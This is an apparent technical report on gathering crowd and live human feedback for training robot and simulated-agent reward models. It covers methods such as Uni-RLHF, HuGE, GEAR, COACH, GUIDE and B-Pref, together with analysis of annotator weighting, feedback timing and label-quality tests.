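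The researchers also trained simulated robots with three reliable scripted teachers and one that reversed its answers. In a task where an arm sweeps an object into a hole, their method succeeded in about 85% of attempts. RIME, which tries to filter out individual wrong labels, succeeded about half as often, and two other methods stayed near zero. With a running robot, their method earned an average return of about 800, compared with 570 for the best alternative. The gaps were smaller when the fourth teacher answered at random instead.

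That last case is probably closer to a real crowd. Careless paid workers are common, but ones who reverse nearly every answer should be rare, apart from those who have misread the question. The method can also only reverse the answers of people who are consistently wrong. In the simulations, it gave little weight to a teacher that reversed its answers half the time.

Each annotator gets a single α, so someone who judges walking well and driving badly gets an average of the two. The method works even when no two annotators see the same pair, but the proof that it can recover the rewards requires some overlap, so it is worth paying for a few shared queries.

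### When a minority looks like error

Both methods assume that each pair has one right answer and that most annotators are trying to give it, so an annotator with a different preference looks inaccurate.

Suppose most of a crowd prefers fast walking and a few people prefer steady walking. On 80% of the pairs, both preferences lead to the same choice, for example because one robot falls. A careful member of the minority, who follows their own preference 95% of the time, agrees with the majority's view on 77% of the pairs (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). In a log-odds vote, this person counts 41% as much as an equally careful member of the majority. An inattentive worker who gets a random 23% of the pairs wrong would receive the same weight.

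Comparing the low scorers with one another separates careless workers from careful ones who hold a minority view. Two careless workers with 77% accuracy agree on about 65% of the pairs, because their mistakes fall mostly on different pairs. Two careful workers from the minority agree on about 90%. A group that scores low against the majority but agrees strongly among itself has something in common, which could be a preference, a misread rule or a shared AI model. To find out which, the team has to look at the clips or ask the workers.

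If the preferences coincide on only 30% of the pairs, the same careful person in the minority matches the majority 32% of the time and gets a negative weight. The software then counts their vote for the steady robot as a vote for the fast one. Active learning can make this more likely by favouring pairs on which people's values conflict.

Chhan and colleagues showed this effect and used it to separate groups of annotators. They simulated 11 annotators who wanted a one-legged robot to run forward and 4 who wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the minority's weights were mostly below zero and the majority's above it, so the two groups could be told apart. Once the robot could do both, clips that were good in one respect were usually good in the other, and the groups could no longer be distinguished. With 150 annotators, 40 of them in the minority, software grouped people by weight and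 combined the answers within each group. The combined labels were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority.

A low or negative weight is therefore a good reason to investigate an annotator, but not to discard or reverse their answers automatically. Reversing them seems justified when the annotator also gets factual check items backwards, such as which robot fell.

### Learning a reward for each group

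If the groups are real, the project can train a separate reward model for each. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, do this with users who mark single clips as good or bad. They want a few policies instead of one per person, partly because someone has to test every policy before a robot such as a powered exoskeleton can use it. Their method has four steps:

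1. A network learns from everyone's recordings how the robot moves, without using any labels.
2. The software starts with a chosen number of reward models, say three, and places each user in the group whose model best explains that user's labels.
3. It retrains each model on the labels of its own group. The other users' labels count a little too, so that a small group doesn't learn from almost nothing.
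4. It repeats the second and third steps, then trains one policy per group.

Many labels together are enough to identify which model fits a user, even when each label is only weak evidence. If one model gives each of a user's 50 labels a probability of 70% and another gives each 60%, the full set of labels is more than 2,000 times as likely under the first model.

The researchers simulated 30 users with different priorities, such as speed, stability and saving energy, who each labelled 50 or 100 clips. They compared their method with one reward model for everybody, one for each user, and several methods from earlier work. Dividing the users into three or five groups gave the highest average satisfaction on all four robots, and also the highest among the least satisfied 30% of users. This largely held when random errors changed 16% or 28% of the labels. The single model had to fit contradictory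 labels, and the individual models had too few labels to learn from.

These users were all programs, and Kim and colleagues chose the number of groups in advance. Real workers who misread the same rule would also form a group and get their own policy, so each group should first pass the factual check items.

Separate policies only help if each person can use their own. The wearer of an exoskeleton can choose a brisk or gentle setting, and so can a passenger in a car, but a cyclist next to that car can't, so the project has to choose one distance for the car to keep. If 70% of annotators accept half a metre and 30% want a metre and a half, a majority vote gives half a metre and leaves no record of the disagreement. Storing the split as (0.7, 0.3) preserves it, so the people responsible for the car can decide whether to use the larger distance.

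## Collecting feedback while the agent is learning

The checks described so far suit a fixed set of recordings, which workers can label at any time and relabel if something goes wrong. In online collection, however, each batch of answers changes what the agent does next.

The main benefit of collecting feedback during training is that the labels cover what the agent now does. Recordings of a walking robot contain no front flips, so nobody can label one. Online labels also help to correct the reward model, because when the agent discovers behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, annotators soon see clips of it and can mark it down. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their queries at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. For chatbots, *Reinforcement Learning from Human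 Feedback* (2025) names the need for labels on the current model's own output as one of two main challenges of preference data, along with the cost and organisation of collecting it.

Collecting feedback during training requires people to be available whenever the agent needs it, which may be in the middle of the night. Pausing training until they answer leaves the computers or robots idle, but continuing without their answers means the agent keeps learning from an outdated reward model. Labels also become less relevant as the agent learns, because they describe its earlier behaviour.

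### A pipeline that doesn't wait

Uni-RLHF has an online mode in which the agent and the reward model train asynchronously, meaning that neither has to stop for the other. Yuan and colleagues built it to take clips from the agent's stored experience at regular intervals and show them to annotators. Suppose a simulated robot is learning a front flip this way:

1. The robot practises, and the software stores what it does.
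2. Every 10,000 steps, the software picks 20 pairs of recent clips and adds them to a queue.
3. Annotators work through the queue, and their answers go into a shared database.
4. After every 50 new answers, the software refits the reward model, and the robot continues with the new version.
5. After 200 answers, the annotators stop, and the robot goes on practising with the last reward model.

Suppose also that the simulator runs 10,000 steps a minute and that one annotator takes 8 seconds per answer. If training stopped for each batch, the simulator would run for one minute and then wait 2 minutes and 40 seconds, so it would be idle 73% of the time.

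Without the waiting, the queue grows, because 20 pairs arrive each minute and the annotator answers only 7 or 8. The software has queued all 200 pairs after 10 minutes, but the annotator takes almost 28 minutes to answer them. By then the robot has taken about 277,000 steps, while the newest clip comes from the first 100,000. If the robot first managed a flip at step 150,000, none of the 200 labeled pairs shows one.

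A simple remedy is to show the newest pairs first and delete the old ones. The annotator still gives 200 answers in about 27 minutes, but the answers now cover the whole period, and no clip is more than about 20,000 steps old. The software throws away more than half the pairs it prepares, which is a minor loss in simulation.

A crowd has the opposite problem, because one agent can't keep many people busy. With thirty annotators, ten would have nothing to do in each batch, and the rest would finish in about 8 seconds and then wait 52 seconds for the next one. The crowd would use up the 200 labels in the first 10 minutes. A project with a large live crowd therefore needs to train many agents at once or let people come and go.

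### Asking which state is nearer the goal

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduces Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a method designed for annotators who give feedback intermittently. An annotator sees pictures of the goal and of two states the robot has reached, and clicks on the state closer to the goal. A network learns from these answers, using the Bradley-Terry model, to estimate d, the distance of any state from the goal.

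In most methods in this report, the agent would now try to maximise the learned score. HuGE uses the score only to decide where the robot should explore. The software picks a state s that the robot has already reached, with probability

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{-\alpha d(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\alpha d(s')}}$$

The sum runs over the states reached so far, and α sets how strongly the estimates affect the choice of state. The robot returns to the chosen state and acts at random from there, which may take it somewhere new. The policy then learns by imitating the robot's own recordings. If the robot was trying to open a microwave but knocked over a kettle, the software relabels the recording as a successful example of knocking over a kettle. This is called hindsight relabelling, and it needs no human labels.

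Wrong answers therefore waste time but don't directly teach the policy anything false. Suppose the robot has reached three states with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3. With α = 1, the software picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Even if the labels are so bad that the third state is really the closest, the robot still explores from it about once in 11 attempts. A robot that maximised the score would keep going to the first state. Setting α = 3 would remove most of this protection, because the software would then pick the third state only about once in 420 attempts.

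Torne and colleagues tested this with synthetic answers in a small maze of four rooms. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the distances the scripted teacher compared, although the whole route was only about 1.6 long. The learned distances then pointed to three places, only one of which was the goal. The agent still reached the goal, but more slowly. It also succeeded when labels stopped before it had found the last room, because the network could extrapolate from the rooms the agent had already found.

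In a simulated block-stacking task, HuGE finished with the blocks in place, while the 2017 method of learning a reward from preferences made almost no progress. Both methods used synthetic answers, and the results were averaged over four runs. The methods differ in more than how they use feedback, so the gap isn't due only to how well they tolerate mistakes.

The tradeoff for this tolerance is a narrower range of tasks. Asking people which state is nearer the goal works for opening a cupboard, but it can't teach a robot to walk gracefully or a car to leave cyclists enough room. The policy learns how to reach a state, but the labels contain no information about which way of getting there people prefer.

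### The HuGE crowd

In the largest test, 109 unpaid volunteers, acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators, helped a simulated robot arm learn to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. They could take part on a phone or computer at any time of day. The instructions suggested giving 30 answers, which took less than two minutes on average. Together, the volunteers therefore spent roughly three hours providing 2,678 labels.

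| HuGE task | Annotators | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated kitchen, crowd | 109 | 2,678 |
| Simulated kitchen, small group | 4 | 1,670 |
| Simulated maze of four rooms | Not stated | 660 |
| Simulated arm pushing a puck past walls | Not stated | 2,780 |
| Real arm moving socks | 1 | About 130 |
| Real arm drawing the letter U | 1 | 150 |

The software asked for 20 labels after every 50 attempts by the robot. If the annotator didn't answer within 30 seconds, the software skipped the rest of the batch and resumed training. An absent annotator therefore delays training by 30 seconds, while labeling all 20 pairs at 4 seconds each takes 80 seconds. Annotators could also click "I don't know" to skip a pair.

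The arm learned better from the crowd's labels than from synthetic ones, which came from a reward that Torne and colleagues call simplistic. It also learned better from the crowd than from the four annotators, which they take as a sign that using a variety of people does no harm. But the crowd gave 60% more labels than the annotators, which could explain the difference. The crowd was also less varied than its 13 countries suggest, since 78 of the 109 people lived in the United States or Spain and nearly half were aged 18 to 24.

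Asking more often made the agent learn in fewer steps but used more labels in total. In the four-room maze, 5 labels per batch worked about as well as 20 or 100, while a single label was clearly worse. If that also holds in the kitchen, the crowd could have given a quarter as many labels. Asking rarely makes sense in a simulator, where extra steps take little time. On a real robot, an hour of practice may cost more than an hour of labelling, so asking often is better. The sock-moving robot got only about one label every 9 to 14 minutes, but it began with five human demonstrations.

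### Remote crowds and real robots

*Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) extended HuGE to real robots that practise without anyone putting them back at the start after each attempt. Its system, GEAR, makes the robot travel back and forth between a start and a goal, so each return trip is also practice.

HuGE's way of choosing states often fails here. A robot in the kitchen may be given a target in the living room that looks close to the goal but that it can't yet reach from there. GEAR first removes such targets. It estimates how often the robot has travelled to each candidate from places like its current one, and keeps only candidates with enough such trips. It then uses human comparisons to choose among the remaining candidates. If there are none, the robot moves at random.

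Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk guided two real robots over the internet, and their feedback replaced a hand-designed reward. For a wheeled robot crossing a furnished room, 40 people gave 453 labels over 8 hours. For an arm pushing an object across a table, 22 people gave 200 labels in one hour. Both robots learned their tasks, although each started with about ten demonstrations, and someone in the room still had to nudge the pushed object out of a corner roughly every half hour.

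The workers earned $0.50 for 12 questions, which took about two minutes. In a simulated test with the same system, 4 of the 12 were check questions, leaving 8 useful labels at 6.25 cents each. At that price, the wheeled robot's 453 labels would cost about $28 before fees. Checking used a third of the paid answers because each person stayed so briefly. The check was still weak because it allowed one wrong answer and one "I don't know", so a person guessing between the two states would pass 31% of the time.

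Balsells and colleagues also compared experts with non-experts, in the simulated four-room maze rather than on the robots:

| Source of feedback | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 66, after excluding 12 | 445 |
| University mailing list, mostly computer science and robotics | 29 | 752 |
| One acquaintance without technical knowledge | 1 | 327 |
| One expert who knew the project well | 1 | 341 |

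Balsells and colleagues report that non-expert feedback didn't make the agent worse. This is encouraging for crowdsourcing, but judging which of two dots is closer to a target takes no expertise. Expertise would probably matter more if annotators had to judge whether a robot's grip was about to fail. The groups also gave different numbers of labels, so the comparison provides little evidence about how useful each label was.

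### Grading an agent as it acts

A person can also grade the agent while watching it live, for example by pressing a plus or minus button. This is evaluative feedback, like the clip ratings described earlier. It feels natural because people train dogs in much the same way. In both cases, whether people praise an action depends on what they have come to expect.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) showed this with a virtual dog. Mechanical Turk workers had to teach it to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

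The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described for two rounds, but in the third round every dog took the detour. The table shows how participants graded the first step of that round.

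| Earlier behaviour | Mean grade for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. The difference between the alright and good groups could be due to chance, but both differed clearly from the bad group. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent because it depends on the learner's current policy as well as the action.

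This is a serious problem when people join at different times. Suppose ten people watch a robot that keeps falling over, and give it +20 when it first manages to shuffle. Ten others join a day later, when the robot can walk, and give the same shuffle −20. A reward model fitted to all the grades scores the shuffle at zero. Everyone agrees that walking is better than shuffling and shuffling is better than falling, but their grades make it look as if they disagree. If one group were smaller, software that estimates trust from agreement would rate that group as less trustworthy.

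MacGlashan and colleagues suggest treating a grade as an estimate of the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the agent usually does:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Q is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V is the average return it can expect from that state. Suppose falling leads to a return of 0, shuffling to 5 and walking to 10. While the robot nearly always falls, V is about 0 and shuffling has an advantage of 5. Once it nearly always walks, V is about 10 and shuffling has an advantage of −5. It is therefore correct for the grade for shuffling to change from positive to negative as the robot learns.

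Their algorithm, COACH, uses each grade immediately to make the action more or less likely, rather than storing it as a lasting reward. If people stop praising behaviour the agent has mastered, the agent keeps that behaviour, because COACH changes nothing without feedback. TAMER, an older method that learns a reward from the grades, can fail when people give less praise. In one test, a wheeled robot had learned from many quick rewards to stay still when it saw a ball. One more reward for staying still then made it drive off, because that reward was smaller than the earlier total and lowered the action's estimated value.

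With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, but its trainer was one of the researchers and watched throughout. A volunteer who drops in for two minutes doesn't know what the agent usually does, so their grades can't reliably measure an advantage. For brief visits, comparisons seem safer because the volunteer can see both behaviours on the screen. If a project needs grades, it can show every newcomer the same reference clips and record which version of the policy received each grade. Asking people from each shift to grade a few identical clips would show how far the grading standard has shifted.

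### Late feedback and GUIDE

Live grades also arrive late, usually by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to MacGlashan and colleagues. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had chosen 6 to 24 more actions by the time a person pressed the button. Their algorithm, COACH, assigned each grade to the action 6 steps earlier and spread some of it over the steps before that. Other methods divide the grade evenly among all the actions in a time window.

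In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the trainer hovers the mouse higher or lower on a scale for as long as the agent runs, instead of making separate button presses. The software reads a grade at every step and adds it to the game's own reward. It shifts the grades back by a fixed time, which was 2 seconds for a bowling game and 1 second for two maze games, one where the agent looked for treasure and one where it chased an opponent.

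The researchers chose these delays by trying the games themselves. If a participant reacts in half a second, their praise would be credited to what the agent did half a second before the action they meant to praise. In a maze, that could be the wrong turn before the right one. Measuring each person's delay in a short warm-up would be an easy improvement.

Fifty adults with no training in the tasks or algorithms each guided their own agents, giving feedback for 10 minutes per game. During that time, a second network learned to predict their feedback from the agent's situation and action, and it then took their place for another 10 minutes. On the maze games, these agents succeeded up to 30 percentage points more often than agents trained on the game's reward alone, and reached the same level in half the time. There was little difference in bowling.

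Letting the network take over saves half the trainer's time, but it relies on a person always giving the same grade to the same action. The virtual-dog experiment suggests otherwise. If the trainer praised a beginner for leaving the first corridor, the network may keep grading that action highly after the agent has learned to find the treasure. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which the network's grades look sensible on new behaviour. They don't compare it with simply stopping the human feedback after 10 minutes, so it's unclear how much the network helps.

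Results also depended on who did the training. Before the games, participants took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and imagining how shapes rotate. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole, and their agents came closer to matching those trained with a carefully written reward. The two tests that involved rotating and fitting shapes best predicted how well the agents did. People with faster reactions also did better in the chasing game, perhaps partly because a 1-second delay suited them. Selecting trainers by such tests might improve the agents, but it would be a poor way to find out what the wider public wants.

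### The largest live crowds

HuGE's crowd of 109 people in 2023 is still the largest to guide a single learning task in the studies described here. No two of GUIDE's 50 participants trained the same agent, so no reward model had to combine their conflicting standards. The largest group to guide learning on real robots is GEAR's, with 40 people.

The more recent tests described here are smaller or simulated. In 2025, Kompatscher and colleagues had ten experts each teach agents alone, and *Residual Reward Models* used five volunteers. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method better suited to a live crowd. It estimates how consistent each trainer is while the agent learns, and asks for feedback only where the agent is unsure what to do. But the test used a pre-trained model in place of human trainers, so it doesn't show how well the method works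 with people who arrive late, leave early or change their standards.

HuGE involved about as many people as Uni-RLHF's offline collection, which used roughly 100 workers, but it collected about 23 times fewer labels. Its volunteers answered about 25 questions each, which is too few to estimate each person's accuracy or teach them detailed rules.

Working in rounds is a practical compromise for many projects. The agent trains for a while, the crowd labels a batch of its latest behaviour, and training resumes with a new reward model. If a project splits 2,000 queries into five rounds and wants three answers to each, ten workers can finish a round in about 16 minutes. The workers can all see the same range of behaviour, and the team has time to check their answers before the agent learns from them. In their 2026 study of freeform preferences, Torne and colleagues recorded how the labels for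 a robot folding shorts were divided among different qualities at each iteration. Researchers can use such a record to see whether annotators' attention has shifted, for example from whether the robot finishes the job to how neatly it does it.

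## Testing whether the collected feedback is good enough

A team can test its labels by comparing them with experts' answers, by checking how well a reward model predicts them, by scoring a policy trained on them, or by having people watch that policy. The tests later in this list come closer to measuring what the team wants to know, but more factors affect their results, so a bad result is harder to trace back to the labels.

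### Four tests, from labels to behaviour

Agreement with experts is the easiest test, because the project already has the check items. In Uni-RLHF's left-turn task, agreement reached 98%. But such a high average can hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose 3% of the pairs contain a near miss, and workers get two-thirds of those wrong and everything else right. Overall agreement is still 98%, yet most of the near-miss labels would train the car toward the wrong behavior. Rare events therefore need their own check items, with agreement on them measured separately.

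For the second test, the team sets aside some of the labelled pairs, trains the reward model on the rest, and counts how often it predicts the answers it hasn't seen. Errors in those answers limit the result. If the labels are right with probability p, the model is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$a = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If 88% of the test labels are correct, a perfect reward model scores only 88%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores about 80%. Shared mistakes raise the score instead. If all the workers misread the same rule, the model learns the misreading and is marked correct for repeating it. The clips in the test pairs should also be new to the model, or it may score well by remembering them.

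Yuan and colleagues report high and stable prediction accuracy on four locomotion tasks, with step-by-step rewards that closely followed the built-in ones. An accurate reward model can still train a bad policy, as happened with the robot arm that never opened the drawer. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason, which is that comparisons determine only the total reward for a whole clip, while most training algorithms use the value of each step.

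A test on whole clips can't show whether the reward for each step is right. If a clip shows an arm reaching for a door handle and then pulling it, rewards of 1 and 1 for the two steps have the same total as rewards of 3 and −1. Both pairs predict the same answer when someone compares the clip with another, but the second penalizes the robot for pulling the handle. In ten simulated arm tasks with 500 synthetic comparisons each, Taranovic and colleagues got an average success rate of 78% when they weighted whole segments during training. When they used single steps instead, the rate was 67% or 63%, depending on the type of network.

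The third test is to train a policy and score it, usually by the built-in reward or by how often it completes the task. A poor score may come from the labels, the reward model, the training algorithm or the recordings. A good score can also mislead, because an offline agent may do well just by copying good recordings.

In the fourth test, people watch the trained policies and say which is better. This works even when nobody has written a reward function. The judges shouldn't know which policy is which, and preferably shouldn't be the people who gave the labels, who would misread the behavior in the same ways. If people prefer one policy 60% of the time, about 190 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. With 20-second runs played side by side and 4 seconds to decide, that takes 1.3 hours and costs about $19 at $15 an hour. The judges should see several training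 runs of each method, because a single run may have been lucky. They can still miss anything the camera doesn't show.

### Crowd labels, scripted labels and the built-in reward

Uni-RLHF's main comparison uses the third test. Yuan and colleagues trained policies on the same recordings with three different rewards: the built-in reward, one learned from a scripted teacher's labels, and one learned from crowd labels.

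They repeated this with three offline algorithms. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) learns only from actions that appear in the recordings. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) lowers its value estimates for actions that don't appear there. TD3BC adds a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. They also used two types of reward model. The simple one scores each step separately, while the transformer also takes earlier steps into account and gives some steps more weight than others.

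In the table, 0 is a random agent's score and 100 is an expert's. Each locomotion and robot-hand row averages scores over nine datasets, and each maze row averages over six.

| Domain and algorithm | Built-in reward | Scripted, simple | Crowd, simple | Scripted, transformer | Crowd, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Locomotion, CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
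| Locomotion, TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Maze, IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Maze, CQL | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| Maze, TD3BC | 19.3 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 2.1 | 42.4 | 40.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| Robot hand, TD3BC | 14.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

The first row is the most encouraging for crowdsourcing. With IQL and the simple reward model, feedback from people with no robotics experience worked about as well as feedback from a script that could read the true reward, scoring 73.3 against 73.7. Both scores were about 8 points below the score with the built-in reward. The spreads that Yuan and colleagues report suggest that this gap is too large to be chance variation between training runs.

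The Atari experiments used a version of CQL, and the driving experiments used IQL. Performance is measured by the game's own score in Atari and by the share of drives that reached the goal in driving.

| Task | Built-in reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
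| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 314 |
| Driving, straight road | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Driving, left turn | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Driving, cars cutting in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Driving, average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Yuan and colleagues write that crowd labels consistently outperformed scripted ones in the games. The averages all favor crowd labels, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the differences are much smaller than the spread between runs. The advantage is clear in Breakout. Yuan and colleagues think people notice details that a simple reward misses. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it seems plausible for Breakout. In many two-second clips the ball doesn't hit a brick, so the returns are equal and a script can't tell which clip is better, but a person can see that one of the paddles is about to miss the ball.

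In driving, the crowd averaged 0.71 and the built-in reward averaged 0.70, but the crowd's lead comes entirely from the left turn. The built-in reward did better on the other two tasks.

### The same labels with another algorithm

Whether crowd labels beat scripted ones in the first table depends on which algorithm and reward model Yuan and colleagues used. With IQL, scripted labels did better in all three domains, whichever reward model they used. With CQL and TD3BC, crowd labels did better in all three domains when the reward model was the transformer, but scripted labels did better in five of the six combinations of algorithm and domain when it was the simple model.

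Single datasets vary even more. One of them contains recordings of Hopper, the one-legged robot, from the early part of its training. These are the scores from the crowd's labels:

| Algorithm | Simple reward model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 87.1 | 22.7 |
| CQL | 1.8 | 53.0 |
| TD3BC | 25.8 | 41.4 |

All six cells use the same labels. A team that had tried only CQL with the simple model would have concluded that its crowd had failed, and might have paid to collect new labels.

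The built-in reward isn't a reliable ceiling either. When a robot hand learned to twirl a pen from expert recordings using IQL, the built-in reward scored 128 and the crowd's labels, with the simple model, scored 120. With CQL the scores were −1 and 121, and with TD3BC they were 123 and 11. The surprising gap between CQL's robot-hand averages, 2.1 for the built-in reward and 40.2 for the crowd's labels, comes from three expert datasets like this one. On the other six, both average 3.4. CQL evidently couldn't use the built-in reward in its original form, so the gap isn't good evidence that the crowd's labels captured pen-twirling better.

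It therefore makes sense to test crowd labels with at least two algorithms and, if a built-in reward exists, to train on scripted labels from the same clips as well. If crowd and scripted labels both fail with one algorithm and work with another, as on the Hopper recordings, the crowd probably didn't cause the failure.

### Three runs and some repeated numbers

Every score averages only three training runs with different random starting settings (seeds), so one bad run can change the conclusion. With IQL and the simple reward model, the crowd's labels led to a score of 91.2 ± 62.3 on expert recordings of a robot hand hammering a nail, while the other kinds of reward led to scores between 126 and 129. Two runs at about 127 and one at about 19 would give about that average and spread. The shortfall on this dataset accounts for nearly all of the crowd's 4-point deficit against scripted labels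 in the robot-hand row. The apparent difference in label quality across nine datasets may therefore come from one failed run out of 27.

The three runs also share the same labels, so their spread shows how much scores vary because of randomness in training, but not how much they would change if another group of workers had labelled the clips.

Some of the baseline entries look like copying mistakes. The built-in reward's results on the three datasets for Walker, the two-legged robot, are identical for IQL and TD3BC, including the spreads (80.91 ± 3.17, 82.15 ± 3.03 and 111.72 ± 0.86). TD3BC's built-in result on the Hopper recordings, 64.42 ± 21.52, also appears as IQL's result with scripted labels and the transformer. This makes four of the nine entries behind TD3BC's locomotion baseline of 76.5 doubtful. The crowd and scripted columns for TD3BC don't have this problem, so one can still compare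 the two, but it's hard to say how far either fell short of the built-in reward.

### Scoring people by the reward they were meant to replace

Most of these scores are circular, because the scripted teacher takes its answers from the built-in reward and the test then scores the policy by the same reward. Human feedback therefore scores worse whenever people want something other than what that reward measures.

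For example, under Uni-RLHF's rules, annotators should prefer a normal walk to a longer hop. The built-in reward depends mainly on speed, so a robot that hops further would score higher than one that walks normally. Some of the 8-point gap in locomotion could come from cases like this and some from bad labels, but the scores don't show how much comes from each.

If a policy trained on the crowd's feedback scores well on the built-in reward, the team has shown only that people can reproduce a formula somebody had already written. Human feedback is most useful for tasks that have no such formula, and the test can't be run on those tasks.

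The circularity does no harm when researchers are testing an algorithm. *B-Pref* divides the return of an agent trained on preferences by the return of one trained on the true reward:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{return after learning from preferences}}{\text{return after learning from the true reward}}$$

Here the goal is known by design, and the ratio measures how much of it the algorithm recovered. Using the same kind of number to grade human judgment is a problem.

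It helps to measure plain facts about the behaviour, such as whether a car reaches its goal. Nearly everyone agrees that it should, so the driving success rates are fairer to the crowd than the locomotion scores. Yuan and colleagues also measured speed and jerk (how abruptly the car's acceleration changes) and concluded, on thin evidence, that the crowd's policy was more conservative and rule-following. The crowd's car was slower on the straight road, at 12.6 against 13.7, but slightly faster in the other two tasks, and its average jerk was only 2% lower. They do show one left turn in which the crowd's car waits behind another vehicle while the car trained on the built-in reward drives into it. A blind comparison of a few hundred drives would have better tested whether people like how the car behaves.

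### Why researchers still simulate annotators

*B-Pref* gives two reasons for using simulated annotators. They answer immediately, and the researcher knows the criteria they judge by and can therefore measure success.

Speed matters most in online collection, where each agent produces its own clips and so needs its own labels. *B-Pref* compares two main algorithms on four tasks with ten runs each, or 80 runs in total. If each run needed 1,000 human answers at 8 seconds each, labelling would take about 178 hours, and the researchers would have to repeat it whenever they changed a setting. Offline labels avoid this because one set can be reused for any number of algorithms.

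A teacher that always picks the clip with the higher return is too good to be realistic, so *B-Pref* adds one flaw at a time:

| Simulated teacher | How it differs from a perfect one |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers at random |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips fall below a minimum return |
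| Equal | Calls a tie if the two returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

With the myopic teacher, the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry just over half the weight, so a stumble at the start hardly counts.

Both algorithms often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. Ties and skips were less harmful, and on a four-legged robot they gave better results than perfect answers did. This is a good argument for offering annotators both options.

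*B-Pref* acknowledges that one flaw alone may not describe a real person, and says that researchers can combine them. But all its simulated teachers work from one reward, and their errors don't depend on what is happening in the clip. Suppose a project has 2,000 labels, and 200 of them compare a robot that drags a leg with one that doesn't. If 10% of all answers are wrong at random, about 180 of those 200 are still right, and the reward model learns that dragging is bad. If the crowd misses the problem and picks the dragging robot in all 200 comparisons, but gets everything else right, the error rate is also 10%, but the model learns that dragging is good. An algorithm that copes with random errors may therefore fail when the errors are concentrated on one behavior.

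Some evidence suggests that simulated and human labels differ. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Changyeon Kim and colleagues, who collected small batches of expert feedback and found that it often disagreed with synthetic labels. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2024 study by Metcalf and colleagues that found discrepancies between preference-learning algorithms depending on whether the feedback was simulated or human. If these differences are real, methods ranked using simulated feedback may rank differently with feedback from a crowd.

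### How few methods meet real people

Muslimani and Taylor also reviewed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors. Their list shows 22 that did, though the exact count is uncertain because one paper is listed both as having done so and as not having done so. Of these, 41% (about nine studies) included non-experts. None gave enough information about who the participants were. Eighteen of the 22 reported the number of participants, and the median was 19.

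The review isn't exhaustive, because it leaves out preprints, purely theoretical papers and anything about language models. Its search also started from Google and from papers that cite two well-known methods. Still, the sample would have to be very unrepresentative for the field to be testing its methods on crowds regularly.

Muslimani and Taylor's study shows one reason why. Their method first trains the reward model to give recordings of random behaviour the lowest possible reward. In their test, 16 people trained agents to swing up and balance a pole. Each person gave 40 or 48 answers for each of two methods, in a session that lasted between an hour and an hour and a half, including instructions and practice. The researchers chose these tasks because they need few answers. Human tests of online methods may therefore tend to cover the easiest tasks.

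The new method did significantly better than the older one on both tasks, in either final score or learning speed. The researchers also found no significant differences between groups of participants, which they call encouraging for non-expert users. But on the simpler task, agents trained by people without a computer science background finished with an average score of 328, compared with 642 for the others. With only seven participants, a difference that large could be due to chance, but it could also be real.

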